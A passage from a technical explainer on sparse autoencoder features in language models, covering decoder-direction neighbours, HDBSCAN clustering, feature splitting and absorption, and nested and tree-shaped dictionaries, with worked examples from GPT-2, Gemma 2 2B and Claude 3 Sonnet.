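| Quality, reliability or suitability | Approval; improvement; "best" | Quality control; suitability; product selection |
| The name Robert | Smoking and health; the name Robert; the word "once" | The name Robert; individuals' names (two features) |
| Order of events in time | Distance and location; lengths of time; verbs of development | Sequences of events; dates; durations |
| Conditional language | Medical procedures; invitations to take part; disappointment | Conditional statements (three features) |

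The neighbours of the quality feature make sense, but those of the conditional feature look random. A fifth feature, for competition and achievement, had decoder neighbours that were features for structured data, vehicle crashes and levels of substances in blood serum. Lin and colleagues chose the six features for a different purpose, so they had no reason to pick ones with especially good or bad neighbours.

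That purpose was to study nonlocality, their term for how widely the tokens that influence a feature are spread through the preceding text. They measure it in bits, and a score of $H$ bits corresponds to $2^H$ equally influential tokens. The quality feature scored 1.50 bits, or about three tokens, and its decoder neighbours scored between 1.40 and 1.55. Its neighbours by description responded to a much wider context, scoring between 3.93 and 4.52 bits, or 15 to 23 tokens. Lin and colleagues found the same tendency around all six features, though with exceptions. Two features may therefore be close partly because they do a similar kind of job, even when their subjects differ.

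Neighbour lists can also miss features that are obviously related. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) examines features for words that start with particular letters, such as "ab" or "ad". Across 22 of these features in a dictionary of 32,768, the median cosine between pairs was 0.14. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, the median was 0.008, so a typical pair was nearly orthogonal. The comparison used the best available feature for each prefix, even when that feature detected the prefix poorly, which may explain some of the low values. Still, listing the nearest neighbours of one member would not recover this family from the larger dictionary.

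A cosine near −1 does not reliably indicate opposite meaning. In layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, one of the most strongly opposed pairs in a Gemma Scope dictionary, at −0.99, consists of a feature for "Great" in titles and a feature for questions about measurements. Features for antonyms such as happiness and sadness have cosines that are, on average, close to those of random pairs. Happiness and sadness are both emotions, and people write about them in similar sentences, so it is not very surprising that their features don't point in opposite directions. Features with a high positive cosine can also have labels that seem unrelated. The closest pair in the same dictionary, at 0.92, combines a feature labelled as weather with one labelled as scientific terminology. Either the labels are wrong or the two features add nearly the same vector for unrelated reasons, and the cosine is not enough to determine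 which.

### How HDBSCAN finds groups

Every feature has ten nearest neighbours, even if none of them is related to it. A clustering algorithm can leave such a feature out of every cluster. The usual choice for decoder directions is HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups without requiring the number of groups in advance. The steps below follow *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) and *Exploring the Feasibility of Employing a Hybrid Machine Learning Method* (2025), which applied HDBSCAN to chatbot conversations and student essays.

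1. Measure how crowded each feature's surroundings are. The core distance is the distance to the feature's $k$-th nearest neighbour, where $k$ is a setting called min_samples.
2. Replace the distance between features $a$ and $b$ with the mutual reachability distance, $\max\{\text{core}(a),\ \text{core}(b),\ d(a,b)\}$. This pushes features in sparse regions away from everything else.
3. Connect all the features in a tree with the smallest possible total length under the new distance.
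4. Cut the links of the tree, starting with the longest. The tree breaks into groups, which break into smaller groups. A fragment with fewer features than min_cluster_size does not count as a new cluster.
5. Keep the groups that hold together over a wide range of distances, and label all the features outside them as noise.

Suppose $k$ is 3 and five weekday features all have cosines of 0.6 with one another. Their cosine distances are 0.4, so each has a core distance of 0.4. Another feature has a cosine of 0.4 with "Monday" but only 0.1 with everything else. Its third-nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.9, so its mutual reachability distance to "Monday" is 0.9 instead of 0.6. It can join the weekdays only at a threshold of at least 0.9, which is loose enough that barely related features would join too.

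The same rule excludes very close pairs. If two features have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and at most 0.1 with all others, both have a core distance of at least 0.9 and end up as noise. A feature labelled as noise can therefore have a close neighbour, and the label doesn't indicate whether the feature is meaningful. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), which used HDBSCAN on recordings of brain activity, similarly notes that a "noise" segment is one that the algorithm left unassigned, and that the recording itself may be clean.

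### Clustering GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B

*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, an informal write-up from 2024, applies HDBSCAN to the decoder directions of dictionaries for every layer of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using cosine similarity. Bricken and colleagues had instead clustered a ten-dimensional UMAP. The reported settings are a minimum cluster size of 3, min_samples of 3 and an ε of 0.3. If ε has its usual role in HDBSCAN, the algorithm did not split groups whose links were shorter than 0.3, which corresponds to cosines above 0.7.

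Most features did not join any cluster. In every layer of Gemma 2 2B, HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of the features as noise, so fewer than 1,640 of the 16,384 features in each dictionary were in clusters. The clustered share was higher in GPT-2, but even in the best layer it was only about 35%. The team had hoped that the noise group would collect useless features, such as those that fire only at the start of a text, but it included most of the dictionary.

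The clusters that the write-up describes are easy to read:

| Layer of GPT-2 | Features in the cluster | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | Compass directions |
| 5 | 8 | Days of the week, and "yesterday" |
| 5 | 5 | The word "side" in several senses |
| 8 | 11 | Cooking |

The compass cluster contains four features for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Chance cannot explain this grouping, because even if 50 of the 24,576 features in that dictionary fired on compass words, fewer than one in $10^{45}$ random sets of 17 features would consist entirely of them. The probability would still be negligible if the cluster had been chosen as the best example from a thousand.

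The cooking cluster is harder to judge. GPT-4o mini described six of its features in terms of food, but the other five in terms of spatial relationships, adjustments, punctuation or numbers. According to the write-up, the cluster reveals what the individual labels missed. This is plausible, since recipes contain many numbers and commas. But the description of the whole cluster would probably mention cooking even if those five features were unrelated to it, because the six food features would dominate. Checking how often the five fire outside recipes would show whether they are specific to cooking.

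A larger problem is how the examples were selected. HDBSCAN numbers its clusters consecutively, and the weekday cluster is number 1296, so layer 5 alone must have had about 1,300 clusters. If no more than 35% of that layer's features were in clusters, the average cluster had fewer than seven members. The write-up describes only a handful of clusters from the whole model, which shows that some are readable but not what share. A fairer test would draw clusters at random, mix them with random groups of the same size, and have judges rate them all without knowing which were which. It could also include groups made from a random feature and its nearest neighbours, since a neighbour list may work just as well.

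The noise figures also depend on the settings, as the write-up notes for GPT-2's last layer. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) ran HDBSCAN 11,760 times on text embeddings, with minimum cluster sizes from 3 to 100 and min_samples from 1 to 10. The number of clusters changed with the settings, but there were usually several. A similar sweep on decoder directions would show whether the 90% figure reflects Gemma's features or mainly the rule that a feature must have at least three close neighbours. HDBSCAN leaving a feature out is weak evidence that it has no related features.

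### Graph and spectral clustering

Other methods define a cluster differently, so they give different groups. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes a simple method that links every two features whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. The aim was to find groups of features that jointly represent one thing. In GPT-2, the paper's clustering approach recovered groups for days, months and years, whose representations lie on circles.

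Connected sets can form chains that link dissimilar features. If features A, B and C lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, then A and B have a cosine of 0.5, as do B and C. A threshold of 0.5 therefore puts all three in one cluster, although A and C have a cosine of −0.5. HDBSCAN's core distances make chains less likely but leave many features out of the clusters. Spectral clustering groups features using the main patterns in the whole table of similarities. It normally assigns every feature to a cluster, and the user must choose the number of clusters.

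*HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective* gives no figures for alternatives to HDBSCAN. In reply to a reader, the team said it had tried k-means, which assigns every feature to a group, and agglomerative clustering, which merges features step by step, with mixed results. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives figures, but they measure the shape of clusters, not their meaning. It uses spectral clustering for GPT-2's features, and for those of the open model Mistral-7B it links features with cosines of at least 0.5. For every cluster with more than three features, it counts how many dimensions are needed to capture 80% of the variation among its features. The median ratio of features to dimensions was 2.18 in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B.

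The paper interprets these ratios as a sign that several features share a low-dimensional structure. The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio expected for a cluster without such structure. If a cluster's $n$ directions are all equally far apart, its variation is spread evenly over $n-1$ dimensions, so capturing 80% of it takes about $0.8(n-1)$ dimensions. For clusters of four or more features, this gives a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, however tight the cluster is. GPT-2's median is clearly above that range, but Mistral's is only a little above it, so a typical Mistral cluster is not much flatter than a set of equally spaced directions.

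### Whether neighbours have similar effects

Two features with nearly the same decoder direction add nearly the same vector to the activation. It is tempting to conclude that they also do the same thing to the model's output, but the later layers come in between. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* works out the relationship for the simplest case, in which the later layers turn any small change in the activation into a change in the output by multiplying it by a fixed matrix $J$. The similarity between the effects of two features, averaged over all texts, is then

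$$s_{jk} = \rho_{jk}\,\cos(J\mathbf{d}_j,\ J\mathbf{d}_k)$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ measures how much the features fire together, from 0 for never to 1 for always and in proportion. The formula uses the angle between the directions after $J$ has transformed them, which can be quite different from the angle on the map. If the output simply adds up two coordinates of the activation, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have exactly the same effect, although they are at right angles. Conversely, two features with identical directions have an effect similarity of zero if they never fire on the same token. The paper proves that this can happen even when the autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly. It also proves the reverse case, in which two features always fire together but have directions at right angles.

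A feature is more likely to influence another if their directions are close. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how layer 8 of the small model Pythia-160M changes the residual stream. They examined 262,735 combinations of a feature present after layer 7, a feature that a part of layer 8 adds, and a target feature in the resulting stream. They removed the added feature and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its own standard deviations.

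Overall, 14.5% of the combinations had a strong effect. Among those where the added feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% did, but these close pairs accounted for only 6% of strong effects. In 88.0% of the strong effects, neither the added feature nor the earlier one had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the target. In Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked combinations, the figure was 53.6%. High cosine is therefore a good sign of influence, but a search that relied on it alone would miss most of the influences in Pythia.

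In a real language model, the matrix $J$ changes with the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each, trained in different ways on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they found up to 64 contexts in which it fired. In each context, they ran the rest of the model on the reconstruction with and without that feature, and recorded the change in the score of every possible next token.

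Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same line, because it subtracts the decoder direction multiplied by the feature's strength. If the later layers passed this change on consistently, the changes in the output would all point the same way too. Hoang and colleagues tested this by averaging the cosines between the output changes from every pair of contexts. They also looked for weaker patterns, such as changes that lie along one axis but in both directions, or that stay within a few dimensions.

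Features tied to facts were expected to have the most consistent effects, and the analysis used features involved in recalling which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 such features with enough contexts to analyse, only 25 had effects along a single consistent direction. Effects confined to a few dimensions were more common, occurring in 14.0% of the features in one dictionary, 30.3% in another and 36.3% in the third. Most of the remaining features had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns.

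Features for operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word or applying a rule, were even less consistent. Hoang and colleagues selected 239 of them, counting separately for each task and dictionary, and three had a single direction of effect. This is expected for copying, because a feature that helps the model repeat "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise the score of a different word each time. These features still affect the model's performance. In one dictionary, removing the nine features selected for a word-classification task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

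The proportions depend on thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose, and a feature that fits none of their patterns may still have structure that the tests did not cover. All the results come from a single layer of a single model, and from features chosen for a few specific tasks. But only 25 of the 10,632 features had consistent directions by these thresholds, so the thresholds would have to be very far off for such directions to be common.

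These experiments compared each feature's effects across contexts but did not compare neighbouring features. In the same sentence, two features with a cosine of 0.95 and similar strength would probably still have similar effects, because removing either one changes the activation in almost the same way. The effects vary mainly because the sentence varies, and decoder directions contain no information about the sentence. Someone who amplifies a feature from the middle of a cluster about France can predict the vector this adds to the activation, but not which words it will make more likely in a given prompt.

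## Feature splitting in larger dictionaries

The maps and neighbour lists described so far depend on how many features the dictionary has, which researchers choose before training. When they train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrow features often replace one broad feature. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. It changes how many dots a topic has on a map and how tightly they cluster. A reader therefore needs to know whether the narrow features reflect distinctions in the language model or are a by-product of the autoencoder's training.

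### Base64 text at three dictionary sizes

In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues mapped, with 512 features, a single feature seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 features had three, which together covered about the same text. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predicted much the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gave far less weight to digits. This is probably because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another.

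The third feature had no obvious rule. One clue was that it fired strongly on the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Base64 writes every three characters of plain text (ASCII) as four letters or digits, so Bricken and colleagues could decode the passages on which each feature fired most strongly. Only the third feature's passages contained stretches that decoded to readable text. Even a one-layer model therefore distinguishes base64 that encodes text from base64 that encodes something else, a distinction the researchers had not been looking for.

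In the dictionary of 16,384 features, base64 had many more, and they form a tight cluster on the joint map of all three dictionaries.

Splitting also explained some features that had looked like mistakes. The small dictionaries had features that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These features seemed pointless because the model could get the same effect without the layer under study. Bricken and colleagues found that the small dictionary had merged many "P" features into one, and that these appeared separately in larger dictionaries. Each fired in a different context and had different effects on the prediction.

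### Linking broad and narrow features

To trace how features split, Bricken and colleagues compared when the features of different dictionaries fire. Ordinary cosine similarity between firing patterns works badly here because it can be low even when one feature fires only where the other does. Suppose a broad feature fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and a narrow one fires with strength 1 on 9 of those tokens and nowhere else. The cosine similarity of their firing patterns is only $9/\sqrt{100 \times 9} = 0.3$.

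They therefore used a masked cosine similarity, which looks only at the tokens on which one of the two features fires. They calculated it once for each feature's tokens and kept the larger result:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \max_{S \in \{S_a,\,S_b\}} \frac{\sum_{t\in S} f_a(t)\,f_b(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in S} f_a(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t\in S} f_b(t)^2}}$$

Here $S_a$ is the set of tokens on which feature $a$ fires. In the example, the two patterns are identical on the narrow feature's 9 tokens, so the masked similarity is 1. Bricken and colleagues linked two features whenever their masked similarity exceeded about 0.4, a threshold that kept the graph small enough to draw while still showing plenty of splitting.

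That threshold is lenient. If both features always fire with the same strength, the masked similarity is the square root of the share of one feature's tokens on which the other also fires, so a similarity of 0.4 requires only 16% overlap.

The traced example starts with three features for technical writing in the dictionary of 512. One of them fires in mathematical prose, mostly on the word "the", and makes general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to follow. In the dictionary of 16,384, a machine-learning version makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, one for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory does so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". The larger dictionaries also have separate features for "the" and "a", since slightly different nouns follow the two words.

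Bricken and colleagues found that features at one dictionary size both split and merge to form the features at the next. These links therefore do not form a tree, in which every narrow feature would have exactly one broad parent. Some of the merging is probably real, because a feature for "the" in physics papers could descend from both a physics feature and a feature for "the". The lenient threshold may also explain some of it, since a narrow feature can easily overlap by 16% with several broad ones.

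Links of this kind can also join unrelated features. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) examined pairs in which a supposed parent fires whenever its supposed child does. One parent fired on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of its children were narrower time features, but a third fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent also fired on those political words, but only weakly. Masked cosine similarity has the same weakness, because it ignores overall activation strength. If the broad feature in the example above fired at 0.05 instead of 1 on the narrow feature's 9 tokens, the masked similarity would still be 1.

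Features that fire very often cause a similar problem. Cao and colleagues found one that was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, yet qualified as the parent of many unrelated features. They added a second condition, that the decoder directions of both parent and child must point towards the child's concept. They found the concept's direction by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns which direction in activation space best separates text with the concept from text without it. The two time features passed this test, but the political feature failed.

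### Splitting and new coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues saw splitting in a much larger model. Their dictionary of about 1 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet had one San Francisco feature. The dictionary of 4 million had two and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven, all with directions close to the original's.

Larger dictionaries also contain features for concepts that the smaller ones lack. In the same neighbourhood, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features. The smallest dictionary had none, and even its nearest features seemed unrelated. On a map, the San Francisco features would add detail to an existing region, while the earthquake features would add a new topic.

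Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To test for a concept, they gave the model a phrase naming it and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude then described each feature, and a person judged whether the description was specifically about the concept. This procedure misses features that rank below fifth or have vague descriptions, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher.

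Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in the text. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of features that fire at all.

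| Dictionary | Features that fire | San Francisco features | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1.0 million | 1 | just under 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | about 2.7 million | 2 | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | about 12 million | 11 | just under 1 in 12 million |

After Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of firing features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion firing features. The frequencies are approximate because they come from searching for each name with a space on either side, which also counts "lead" when it is a verb.

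The number of firing features and the number of San Francisco features both grew about elevenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest. San Francisco therefore took up roughly the same share of firing features in both, even though the larger dictionary covered many more topics. This is only one city, but it suggests that extra capacity goes to common topics as well as to topics the smaller dictionary missed.

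A model may also represent a concept that is missing from the map. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would be enough to identify New York City, even if the dictionary had no feature for the city itself.

### Stitching dictionaries together

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes a method called stitching, which separates new features from finer versions of old ones. The method adds a single feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented the feature's information, and the combined dictionary adds it twice.

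Testing every combination of features would take too long, so *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* uses cosine similarity instead. For GPT-2, features whose highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. For Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4. The same cosine similarity can therefore indicate a near-duplicate in one model's dictionaries and a new feature in another's.

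In the GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 features (43%) were new by this measure compared with the dictionary of 768. When two GPT-2 dictionaries had the same size, only 6% of features lacked a match above 0.7, so most of the 657 are due to the increase in size. One of the new features fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's average error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on tokens where this feature fires, about twice the rise in the larger dictionary. Adding all 657 features to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The full larger dictionary's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the new features accounted for roughly half of the improvement.

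The remaining features mostly repeated information from the smaller dictionary. To insert them without counting anything twice, the paper linked features whose cosine similarity was above the threshold, then replaced the smaller dictionary's features in each connected group with the larger dictionary's. These swaps almost always reduced the number of features active on a token. A larger dictionary can therefore also describe the same content with fewer active features, because they are more specialized. Some of these specialized features closely resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, which would be odd if each had split off from a single broad parent.

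### Two explanations for splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the language model has an ideal set of very specific features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would recover. In this view, the model packs similar features tightly together, and a small dictionary covers each group with one broad feature. A small dictionary would then be a fair summary of a large one, and choosing the right size would matter less than it might seem.

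The rival explanation is that training for sparsity combines separate features into composites. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* illustrates this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine features can give every combination its own feature, so only one has to fire. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no separate feature for blue. If this explanation is right, a larger dictionary can describe the model less faithfully than a smaller one.

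Under both explanations, narrow features should lie near each other and near the broad feature they replace, so a tight cluster on a map doesn't show which one is correct. Each explanation can also be true of different features, and a larger dictionary may just cut a curved feature into more pieces.

The effect of using a composite feature is easy to work out when one concept implies another. Suppose the model represents a general concept, such as starting with S, by a direction $P$, and a specific one, such as the word "short", by a direction $C$, where $P$ and $C$ are orthogonal unit vectors. $C$ never occurs without $P$, so the activation is $P + C$ whenever the specific concept is present. A dictionary can have one feature for each direction, or it can replace the $C$ feature with a composite one whose direction is $(P+C)/\sqrt{2}$.

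| Dictionary | What fires on $P + C$ | Summed activation | Cosine between the specific feature and $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | $P$ at 1 and $C$ at 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Merged feature | merged feature at $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, and both still have a $P$ feature for text in which the general concept occurs without the specific one. But the sparsity penalty is proportional to the summed activation, so the merged dictionary has the lower loss. Training tends to move the specific feature towards $P$ until they are 45 degrees apart, although the two concepts are at right angles in the model.

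The effect is larger with several specific concepts. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are at right angles and both imply $P$, the two merged directions each have a cosine of 0.71 with $P$ and 0.5 with each other. Both values are far above the chance level of about 0.08 for Gemma 2 2B, so these features would form a clear cluster around the general one. This closeness is informative because it arises from concepts that occur together, but it isn't evidence that the model stores them close together.

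### Feature absorption

In the merged dictionary, the merged feature already supplies the $P$ direction when the specific concept is present, so the $P$ feature does not activate. The $P$ feature therefore appears to detect the general concept but misses the cases where the specific concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

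They proved that absorption lowers the loss for any pair of concepts like the one above. As the degree of merging rises from 0 (separate features) to 1 (full absorption), the penalty keeps falling and the reconstruction stays perfect, so training can reach absorption gradually. The proof allows the merged decoder vector to grow longer than 1, which lowers the summed activation from 2 to 1. If all vectors are fixed at length 1, this sum falls from 2 to 1.62 at half absorption and 1.41 at full absorption.

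In a small simulation, Chanin and colleagues created four concepts with directions at right angles and trained an autoencoder with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the second feature's direction became a mixture of both concepts' directions, and the first feature stopped firing whenever the second concept was present. The features for the two concepts that remained independent were unaffected.

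Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary, its feature still fired alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature fired at 0.67. Training can therefore mix the directions of two concepts even when the relationship between them isn't strict.

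Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real dictionaries using spelling, where the right answer is always known. In a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 (F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). But it didn't fire on "short". A feature that responds to the various forms of that word fired instead.

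Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation experiment to test whether the "short" feature carried first-letter information. Removing the feature reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than removing any other feature did. When they first took out the part of the feature's direction that lay along a linear probe for words starting with S, removing the rest no longer had a significant effect. The model had been using first-letter information that the dictionary stored in a feature that seemed to represent a single word.

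This is strong evidence that composites exist, but the effect would hardly show on a map. The "short" direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, compared with 0.71 in the worked example, which assumes that $P$ and $C$ are equally strong. If their strengths are $p$ and $c$, the merged direction has a cosine of $p/\sqrt{p^2+c^2}$ with $P$, so a value of 0.12 means that the rest of the "short" feature is about eight times as strong as its first-letter part. Absorption will therefore create visible neighbours only where the general concept makes up a large part of the activation.

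Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other groups. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their count is conservative because it includes a case only if all of the main first-letter features are inactive and a single other feature has by far the largest effect on the spelling. It therefore misses partial absorption and cases where several features together produce the effect.

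They don't regard all splitting as harmful. One dictionary had separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". Both were easy to identify, and a user could combine them to recover the general concept. With absorption, the user has no obvious sign that anything is missing.

### Breaking directions into parts

If large dictionaries contain composite features, it should be possible to split those features into parts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tried this with meta-SAEs, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder instead of on a language model's activations. One meta-SAE, trained on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, had 2,304 units and used an average of four of them to reconstruct each direction.

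The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The feature for rugby had parts for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R. As a check, GPT-4o mini used the descriptions of a feature's parts to pick the feature's own description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% for random guessing.

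The parts explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, with only four parts used per direction. For random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random parts would explain only about 5%, though training the parts would raise that figure somewhat. The parts also closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 features, and replacing them with the nearest ordinary features made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The directions in a large dictionary are therefore, to a considerable extent, mixtures of those in a smaller one.

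This result fits the composite reading but doesn't rule out the fine-grained one. If the model itself stored a group of specific features close together, their directions would share a common component, and a meta-SAE would find that component too. The first-letter parts are stronger evidence for the composite reading, because "starts with E" has little to do with what Einstein means but is the kind of general property that Chanin and colleagues saw a specific feature absorb.

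### Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries

A more direct test is to remove the incentive to merge and see whether the dictionary changes. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with dictionaries nested like Russian dolls. Their largest has 65,536 features. During training, the first 2,048 must reconstruct the activation by themselves, and so must the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all five sizes:

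$$\sum_{m} \Big\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d - \sum_{i\le m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2$$

This penalizes absorption. Suppose that $P$ is among the first 2,048 features and the specific feature is not. On the activation $P + C$, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if $P$ fires, because only $C$ is missing. If a merged feature outside that dictionary fires instead of $P$, the error is 2. When $P$ always fires, the specific feature only has to add $C$, so its best direction is perpendicular to $P$ instead of 45 degrees from it.

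Bussmann and colleagues compared ordinary and nested dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested dictionary of 25,000 features kept a general feature for female words alongside separate ones for Lily and Sue.

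They then compared nested dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with standard BatchTopK dictionaries, which keep only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens. The figures below are for an average of 40 active features per token.

| Measure | Standard dictionary | Nested dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
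| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested dictionary also took about 50% longer to train. Its slightly worse reconstruction is expected, because the standard dictionary kept fewer features active partly by merging.

The most important result for maps is that the average cosine between each feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's was substantially lower in the nested dictionaries, as Bussmann and colleagues found. Only the training objective had changed, while the language model, layer and training text were the same, so some of the closeness between neighbours on an ordinary map must come from the objective. The comparison doesn't show how much of the remaining closeness comes from the model, because nested training also affects the features. It favours broad features early on, and the researchers choose where each level ends.

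Nesting is only a partial remedy. Some absorption remains, though the rate is low (0.05), and *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will appear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

Cao and colleagues built the hierarchy into the autoencoder. In their Tree SAE, every feature below the top level has a parent and can fire only when that parent fires. As in a nested dictionary, each level must reconstruct the activation together with the levels above it. If a child does not fire for more than 10 million tokens, the training procedure moves it to a parent with more unexplained error. They report that the Tree SAE has many more parent-child pairs that meet their two conditions than other designs do, with splitting and absorption about as low as in nested dictionaries.

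The design partly guarantees the high number of pairs, because its firing rule enforces one of the conditions and its loss encourages the other. It also gives each feature only one parent, so if features merge as well as split, as Bricken and colleagues found, the tree must leave out some relationships.

### When broad features disappear and return

Two theories from 2026 try to predict when a dictionary will have broad features and when it will have narrow ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, with $k$ members present at once. Each member's direction is the family direction plus a distinctive part of length $\alpha$, and the penalty is a fixed price $\lambda$ for each active feature. Representing every member separately costs $\lambda k$. Representing only the family costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The family direction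 alone is therefore cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha$ = 1, the threshold is 2 for two members and 1.25 for five. Zhang and colleagues also call this outcome absorption, but it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues described, because here the general feature replaces the specific ones.

When Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data, the formula closely predicted the crossover in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a family feature together with features for the distinctive parts. The evidence from the small language model Pythia-160M is less direct. For word families from the lexical database WordNet, they compared how well the dictionary's directions matched the family and its members. The results followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11 for families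 they had held back, after adjusting for family size. But they used a different statistic in each layer, and developed both after family size dominated the measure they had planned to use.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* claims that language models build their representations from a fixed set of atomic features. If so, a dictionary with the right number of active features should recover the most common atoms first and add rarer ones as it grows. Splitting would then be temporary, and broad features that disappear in medium-sized dictionaries should return in larger ones.

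The paper tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Most dots on a small map would therefore stay roughly where they were as the dictionary grew.

Some broad features disappeared and returned. The table tracks the feature for the prefix "a" and shows, for each longer prefix, the share of examples on which the feature fired.

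| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of their cases, and each included some of the "a" direction. Measured against the largest dictionary, the "ab" feature was 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a", and the "ap" feature contained 0.34 parts "a". The shared "a" component adds about 0.36 × 0.34 = 0.12 to the cosine between the two features. This is the same mechanism as in the worked example, but much weaker. The largest dictionary's features count as pure only because the paper uses their directions as the standard, so these mixtures don't show that those features are atomic.

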